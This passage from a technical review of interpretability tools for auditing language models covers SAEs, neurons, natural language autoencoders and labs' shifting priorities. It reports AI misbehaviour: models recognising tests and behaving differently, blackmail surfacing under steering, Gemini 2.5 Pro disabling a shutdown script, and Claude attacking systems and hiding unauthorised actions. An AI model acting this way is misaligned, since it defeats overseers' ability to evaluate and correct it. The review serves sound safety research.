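Such tests need a limit on how strongly the activations are changed, because a large enough change will make any model incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applied the approach to open models and used the strength that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The approach also requires a copy of the model from before the harmful training, which an outside auditor may not have.

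### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave, and the training can leave traces that make the behaviour too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), compared 33 such models with their originals. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the training even on unrelated text. They expect ordinary training, with its varied data and many aims, to leave much weaker and more scattered signals.

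Training a model to hide a behaviour can also introduce accidental faults. In an early version of AuditBench, many models kept writing after their answers and made up the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to the data for the training stage that penalised confessions, where about 11% of the examples mistakenly contained a user's message in place of an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor working on the original models could have spent time investigating this fault instead of the planted behaviour.

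Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data to weaken the traces, but this can cause other problems. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models. The models' activations contained hardly any traces to remove, and adding general chat data made their written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones worked better. In one model, moving the weights 20% of the way back towards the original left the bias just as frequent and made the reasoning and medical accuracy more normal.

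An agent then audited 163 of these models. SAE features and the two other white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but the benefit varied with the type of bias. Greater realism did not consistently make audits harder or easier. A tool that reads words from activations picked up more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. We therefore can't predict performance on real behaviours by lowering scores on planted ones by a fixed amount.

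Off-the-shelf SAEs could do better on real behaviours than on planted ones. AuditBench used an SAE trained on the original Llama model, so the SAE may have lacked features for behaviours added in later training. An SAE trained on the audited model would not have this problem, but no one has yet compared the two kinds of SAE on AuditBench.

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected responses to real users' prompts and measured which changes to each prompt altered the response. An agent read each transcript and predicted whether a given change would alter the response. Neither SAE features nor two tools that describe activations in words improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. The result held for two target models and agents from three companies.

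The experiment tested whether the agent could explain a behaviour, not whether it could find one, because the agent already knew which behaviour to explain and could see it in the transcript. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone changes the prompt or the activations and measures the result. They also point out that most published case studies of this kind don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

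## Neurons and text explanations in place of a dictionary

An auditor can avoid the instability of learned dictionaries by studying the model's own neurons, which change only if the model does. The auditor can also have a language model describe activations in words. These descriptions are easier to read than lists of features, but they come from a trained model, so they may also differ from one training run to the next.

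### What a neuron computes

Each layer of a language model contains a feedforward block, or MLP, which consists of thousands of neurons. In Qwen and many other recent models, neuron $n$ turns the block's input $x$ into a single number:

$$a_n(x) = \text{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $a_n(x)\,w_n$ to the model's activation. The model learned the weights $g_n$, $u_n$ and $w_n$ during its own training. The first factor acts as a gate. When $u_n \cdot x$ is −2, the result is about −7.9 if $g_n \cdot x$ is 4, but only 0.14 if $g_n \cdot x$ is −4. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often study these two "poles" separately.

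Like an SAE feature, a neuron has a direction ($w_n$) and a rule for when it is active. The two rotated dictionaries in the plane example were equally good, but replacing a model's neurons with a rotated set would generally change what the model computes, because SiLU acts on each neuron separately.

### Why researchers turned to SAEs

Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Ryzhenkov and Volkov give the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts must overlap. Researchers used SAEs to separate these concepts. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still described neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread.

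*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but both the tools and the models have changed since.

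Cammarata's explanation is that neurons extend their meaning step by step during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to unrelated things. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on steam engines and on voyages in general.

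### Goodfire's measurements

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons (the "experts") for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

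They then traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. AI agents also ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
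- A simulation based on the description predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. This recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are good results, but random text is an easy comparison. An auditor would want to know whether a neuron for bomb-making stays inactive on ordinary chemistry text. The descriptions also work best for strong activations. The 2.9% is an average over text, so it could hide effects on rare behaviours, as with the tests on unstable features.

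The sparsity result also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. Both shares are well above the 7.8% of expert neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept. At 21.5%, a model with as many neurons as Qwen3-8B (442,368) would need about 95,000 per token. There may therefore be a great many neurons to read, though this doesn't show that they are hard to interpret.

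### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines how a neuron affects the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

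Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

A neuron could add one concept in one context and a different one in another, so the 1% figure doesn't mean that the other 99% of neurons have only one meaning each. An auditor who reads a neuron on a particular prompt may find a clear meaning there, but can't assume that the neuron has that meaning in every context.

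### Using neurons in an audit

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words their outputs promote. Neither method used a trained classifier or labelled examples.

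The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when an auditor can describe a danger but has no examples of it. For steering, adding the neurons' output directions to the activations changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

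Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, which is possible because fine-tuning adjusts the weights without reordering the neurons. They tested models with backdoors (behaviours that a trigger sets off), models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs (subliminal learning). The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and helped an auditor find those behaviours. But the method requires the original model, and Minder and colleagues found that narrow training of this kind leaves unusually clear traces.

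The neurons also helped researchers examine models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score on a knowledge test would have falsely reassured an auditor.

### Choosing which neurons to read

Replacing the dictionary with neurons still leaves the auditor with a long list. The *Neuron Persona Library* shows what it takes to test all of it. This online project pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". For an activation $h$ of typical length $r$, the push was

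$$h \rightarrow h \pm \alpha\, r\, \frac{w_n}{\lVert w_n \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 1.25. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 4%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

Testing every neuron is therefore feasible for one short prompt, but a neuron that has no effect on that prompt may matter on another. Strong pushes also made the results sensitive to computing details. About a third of replies changed when the same prompts were batched differently, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in reruns.

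If both poles of each neuron are counted, Qwen3-8B has nearly as many candidates as the eight combined dictionaries considered earlier, so an auditor runs a similar risk of chance matches. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset used to produce them. Two auditors would therefore start with the same neurons but might describe them differently or choose different ones.

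### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates a whole activation into text, so the auditor does not have to choose units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA uses two modified copies of the audited model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

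Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a model might be thinking about at the end of each. Both copies learn from these guesses, so that the verbalizer starts out writing readable text.
2. The verbalizer describes new activations and the reconstructor rebuilds them. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them.

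The second stage minimises the average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in activations after the first stage and 60% to 80% by the end.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

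### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with responses still in the original language.

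In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the causal effects of SAE features supported this account.

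The NLA's descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens at random from each response and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a standard programming benchmark, compared with under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

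Because one description in 50 is enough, small error rates add up. If 0.1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts:

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards believing it was being tested and fell when they steered it away from that belief. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. These checks support comparisons between conditions but don't show that the model suspected a test in exactly 16% of cases.

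### Results in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the auditing game in which a model has learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such flaws. Without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time and agents with other tools less than 3%. The SAE found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

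The NLA's own training did not include the documents about reward models, though it started as a copy of the model that had been trained on them. It did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

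This is a clear improvement, but by the formula in the previous section, a search with a 15% success rate that finds nothing would lower the estimated probability of hidden behaviour only from 10% to 8.6%.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. According to figures quoted in the forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details. An auditor can check such claims against the text, but not a claim that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

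Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. They also tried deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made descriptions substantially more accurate with a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead.

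*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the reconstruction goal by rewarding the verbalizer for conveying the whole range of activations compatible with a description. The usual reward scores only a single guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward can't distinguish them. On three families of models, the new reward limited the growth of invented detail during training.

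### Whether explanations repeat across runs

An explanation that recurs at several tokens may not recur in a second NLA, since one verbalizer can repeat its own mistake. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their NLA for Qwen3-8B from three seeds. In one test, Qwen invented a result after a tool failed, and they checked whether the NLA's explanations revealed the invention. The scores had "very large seed noise", so they did not use this test to compare versions. An auditor looking for concealed fabrication could reach a different conclusion with an NLA trained from another seed.

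Every score improved during the first 100 steps of training. Reconstruction kept improving throughout, but by step 500 the descriptions had become worse at revealing how Qwen solved mathematics problems and when a passage was written.

A more basic problem is that different descriptions can serve the reconstructor almost equally well. The experiments in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the guesses that Claude supplies in the first stage. Useless additions soon disappeared. When every guess ended with a call to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. Guesses that were deliberately false had a lasting effect:

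| Claude's initial guesses | Variance explained before and after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The NLA trained on false guesses reconstructed activations nearly as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually included the correct last word of the text, which is especially useful for reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more plausible claims. But the experiment shows that an explanation can allow good reconstruction without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also questions the use of reconstruction as a criterion for judging explanations.

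An auditor could train several NLAs and look for claims they share. But if the NLAs all start from the same guesses by Claude, their agreement may reflect those guesses, much as archetypal SAEs agreed partly because they shared a starting point. The auditor would therefore need to vary the initial guesses too.

### When the model changes

Neurons are stable only for a given set of weights. After fine-tuning, an auditor can compare neurons one by one, but has to check that the old descriptions still apply. A model trained from scratch has new neurons with no known counterparts in the old one, so the auditor has to describe and select neurons again.

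NLAs seem to carry over between fine-tuned versions of a model. Anthropic trains them on early versions and applies them to later ones, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not study this transfer carefully. Training a new NLA takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Using an NLA is also slow because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. A 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of explanation, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

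## How laboratories changed their research priorities

Anthropic's use of natural language autoencoders in a pre-release audit was part of a wider change in interpretability research. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of its time on SAEs, and Anthropic's team was trying to break models down completely into interpretable parts. By the end of 2026, both teams had moved towards work with more immediate uses in safety. Their reasons matter to an auditor, because a laboratory may drop a method that works for more urgent work.

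### Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025

When Smith and colleagues published their harmful-intent experiment, they also announced that their team would do less fundamental SAE research. Linear probes had outperformed SAE features on unfamiliar prompts, but the researchers did not think this result alone justified the change. They gave more weight to the overall record, including other groups' disappointing results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had just reported that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did.

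The few clear successes came mostly from narrow or artificial settings, such as recognising regular expressions, a notation programmers use for text patterns. Smith and colleagues accept that any single failure could mean only that the task was a poor fit for SAEs. But they argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

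Smith and colleagues also describe faults in the features themselves. Weak activations often have no clear meaning. Some features are insensitive, meaning they stay inactive on text that fits their explanation, as the "living room" feature did in French. Another fault is absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one. For instance, a feature for animals might stay inactive on the word "lion" because a separate lion feature already covers it. They refer readers elsewhere for a longer list of problems, but do not mention disagreement between seeds when they explain their decision.

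Standard scores can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Researchers usually average the quality of explanations over all features equally. Suppose 9,900 features have an explanation score of 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while 100 features have a score of 0.1 and are each active on 20%. The ordinary average is 0.89. But a typical token activates about 10 of the clear features and 20 of the unclear ones, so the average weighted by frequency is much lower:

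$$\frac{9.9 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.1}{9.9 + 20} \approx 0.36$$

Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted score as well. In the same post, they reduced the number of very frequent features in JumpReLU SAEs by changing the sparsity penalty. If $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, the new penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i f_i \left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

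where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. A feature far below $f_0$ incurs almost the same penalty as before, while one at ten times $f_0$ incurs eleven times as much. The change removed most of the very frequent features at a small cost in reconstruction.

The researchers suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they did not conclude that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and thought that future work should study why SAEs fail on practical tasks instead of pursuing small gains in reconstruction. They moved their own effort to comparing models before and after training, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

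### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind turned this experience into a general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole neural networks. Instead, they start with a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, such as finding hidden goals in future models. They then choose a "proxy task", such as an auditing game, where measurable results on current models should track progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

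The team's own SAE research is one of the main examples. Nanda and colleagues think they made a tactical error in 2024 by judging progress from reconstruction and sparsity. A lower reconstruction error is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much error a useful SAE can have. They learned more once they tested SAEs on practical tasks. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said SAEs were good for generating unexpected hypotheses, but worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew the concept.

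Researchers found features that distinguish people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or say "I don't know" to a simple question. These changes were stronger evidence that the features track what the model knows than the features' explanations alone.

For known concepts, the team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. To make it less aware of being tested, researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the activation $x$ during the evaluation:

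$$x' = x - \alpha\,(x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{real}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This method needs only one pair of prompts and no trained dictionary, so SAE seeds don't affect it. SAEs did no better, although researchers had hoped that they would provide cleaner directions for this kind of work.

The 8% figure does not directly measure how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in real use. Steering can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues think it is hard to show that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out blackmail, one of the behaviours in question. The result therefore depends partly on which vector the researchers choose.

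Another investigation needed no access to activations. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro mathematics problems and told it that the computer would shut it down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. An auditor who started by searching for a "self-preservation" feature might have taken much longer to reach a less certain answer.

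Nanda and colleagues also expect more from research on small or artificial models, such as GPT-2 Small, before they accept that its results matter for current models. Much of the evidence on seed stability comes from GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, so by this standard it needs a stronger argument that it applies to the models auditors will examine.

### Anthropic's update of December 2026

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

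Anthropic changed its research priorities partly because it now needs interpretability for its daily safety work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Lindsey argues that interpretability is well suited to answering both questions.

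Lindsey also worries that models' written reasoning will become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore has more reason to build monitors that read activations.

This concern also affects DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods. Reading the written reasoning worked in the shutdown investigation because Gemini's confusion was visible there. The same method could fail on a model that does more of its reasoning in its activations, and a tool that now performs worse might then work better. Researchers therefore have to repeat the comparison between methods as models change.

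Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks more tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are one example of these tools, and they can mislead by inventing details.

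The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is another tool for reading activations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer, and this map converts an activation into words. Very noisy tables from some positions distort the average.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each cluster and combines the tables using learned weights, which in practice mostly exclude clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the new lens revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Neither lens requires a sparse dictionary, but the clusters may depend on a random starting point, so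 an auditor should still check that the readings repeat.

None of Lindsey's reasons for the change concerns features that differ between seeds. Such features may have made it harder to explain a model completely, but Lindsey does not make that connection.

Anthropic's team also works differently from DeepMind's. Nanda and colleagues describe Lindsey as wary of focusing too much on measurable tasks during research, though he finds them useful as a final check. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, researchers were initially curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They did not set out to raise its rate of blackmail, and choosing a steering vector for that purpose would have made the result meaningless.

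### Continued work on sparse autoencoders

Anthropic was still publishing SAE research in 2026. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included work on using features' connections to later parts of a model to predict which features will steer its behaviour. In the June issue, Der, Kamath and Thompson call SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers typically start with a transcript that shows something worrying and look for the important features active in it. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts or trace the features' influence on the model's output.

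The difficulty is the number of features. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 feature activations to examine, many of them related to syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues reduce this number by averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before passing them to the SAE:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

A turn-averaged SAE gives about 100 active features for an entire reply. The researchers trained one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large collection of conversations, and compared it with an ordinary SAE. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about arithmetic and digits, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles.

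In a broader comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick out a turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often identify specific words. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

Averaging also makes brief signals harder to detect in an audit. If a concept has strength $s$ on only $m$ of the $T$ tokens, it contributes $sm/T$ to the average. A sign of deception on 2 tokens of a 500-token reply would shrink to 0.4% of its original strength, and the SAE could easily miss it. Turn-averaged features are therefore better for finding the general character of a reply than a brief lapse within it.

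Song and colleagues draw a different lesson from the problems with SAEs. They want the field to prioritise consistency, and they treat instability as something researchers can measure and reduce. Nanda and colleagues would ask whether success on that measure brings anyone closer to a safety goal. The evidence that it does is weak so far, since Choi and colleagues made features more repeatable without making them better detectors. A more relevant test would compare how many hidden behaviours two groups of auditors find, one using a stable dictionary and the other an unstable one.

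### The case against judging by immediate results

Other researchers object to pragmatic interpretability as a whole. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares simpler methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know when it will stop working on a new kind of model.

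Gao agrees that researchers need measurable progress but wants to measure understanding itself. One test replaces a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Another checks whether a proposed circuit, a small set of connected parts, accounts for a behaviour. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones.

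Gao's main example of progress doesn't use SAEs, although he was the lead author of the 2024 work on TopK SAEs. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team trained new models with sparse connections to make them easier to understand, and explained tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. An auditor would need techniques that work on existing models, and Gao expects that researchers can extend these techniques to them.

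One reply to Gao's post questions whether full understanding is possible, since a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model contradicts it. Another reply points out a weakness of pragmatic methods. If developers repeatedly change a model so that it passes a monitor's checks, the model may learn to avoid detection. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the problem instead.

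*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that comparing interpretability tools with black-box methods favours the wrong research. Interpretability tools take extra work to build, so judging them by immediate results favours tools that pass the test over those that improve understanding. A method that loses such a comparison early in its development could still be worth pursuing.

This argument is somewhat convincing for search, where researchers have only begun to compare tools. It is less convincing for detection, because in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, more than a year of new SAE types did not significantly improve probing. To distinguish slow progress from no progress, people who defend a method because it is young also need to say what result would change their minds.

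Proxy tasks have a similar problem. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of DeepMind's approach, objects that the approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend that researchers regularly look for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge. In their example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test made of such statements and still miss strategic deception.

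### Instability, failed comparisons and urgency

DeepMind changed its view of SAEs mainly because they failed to outperform simpler methods. Smith and colleagues base their decision on these results, and Nanda and colleagues doubt that they could have reached a similar conclusion with any confidence without practical tasks. The case was stronger because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five. But Nanda and colleagues would want frequent practical tests even if AGI were 20 years away.

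Urgency seems to have mattered more at Anthropic, which needed investigations and monitors immediately because of incidents and because models' written reasoning had become less informative. The older programme also became less attractive because full decomposition was difficult. An SAE can help with an investigation even if it never gives a complete account of the model, so these pressures do not count against SAEs in particular.

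Instability played at most an indirect part in these changes. It supports Smith and colleagues' view that current SAEs fall far short of finding a model's "true" concepts, if such concepts exist. But even if every seed had produced the same dictionary, SAE features would still not have beaten linear probes, and Anthropic would have needed monitors just as much. The researchers who turned to neurons also had other reasons. Cammarata argues that neurons are much clearer than the field believed, and Shone and Dunlap wanted tools that need neither a trained dictionary nor labelled examples.

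An auditor therefore can't treat either laboratory's decision as a finding about unstable features. DeepMind's experiment compared SAEs with probes. It didn't compare SAEs trained from different seeds, so it doesn't show how many hidden behaviours an auditor would miss by relying on a single dictionary.
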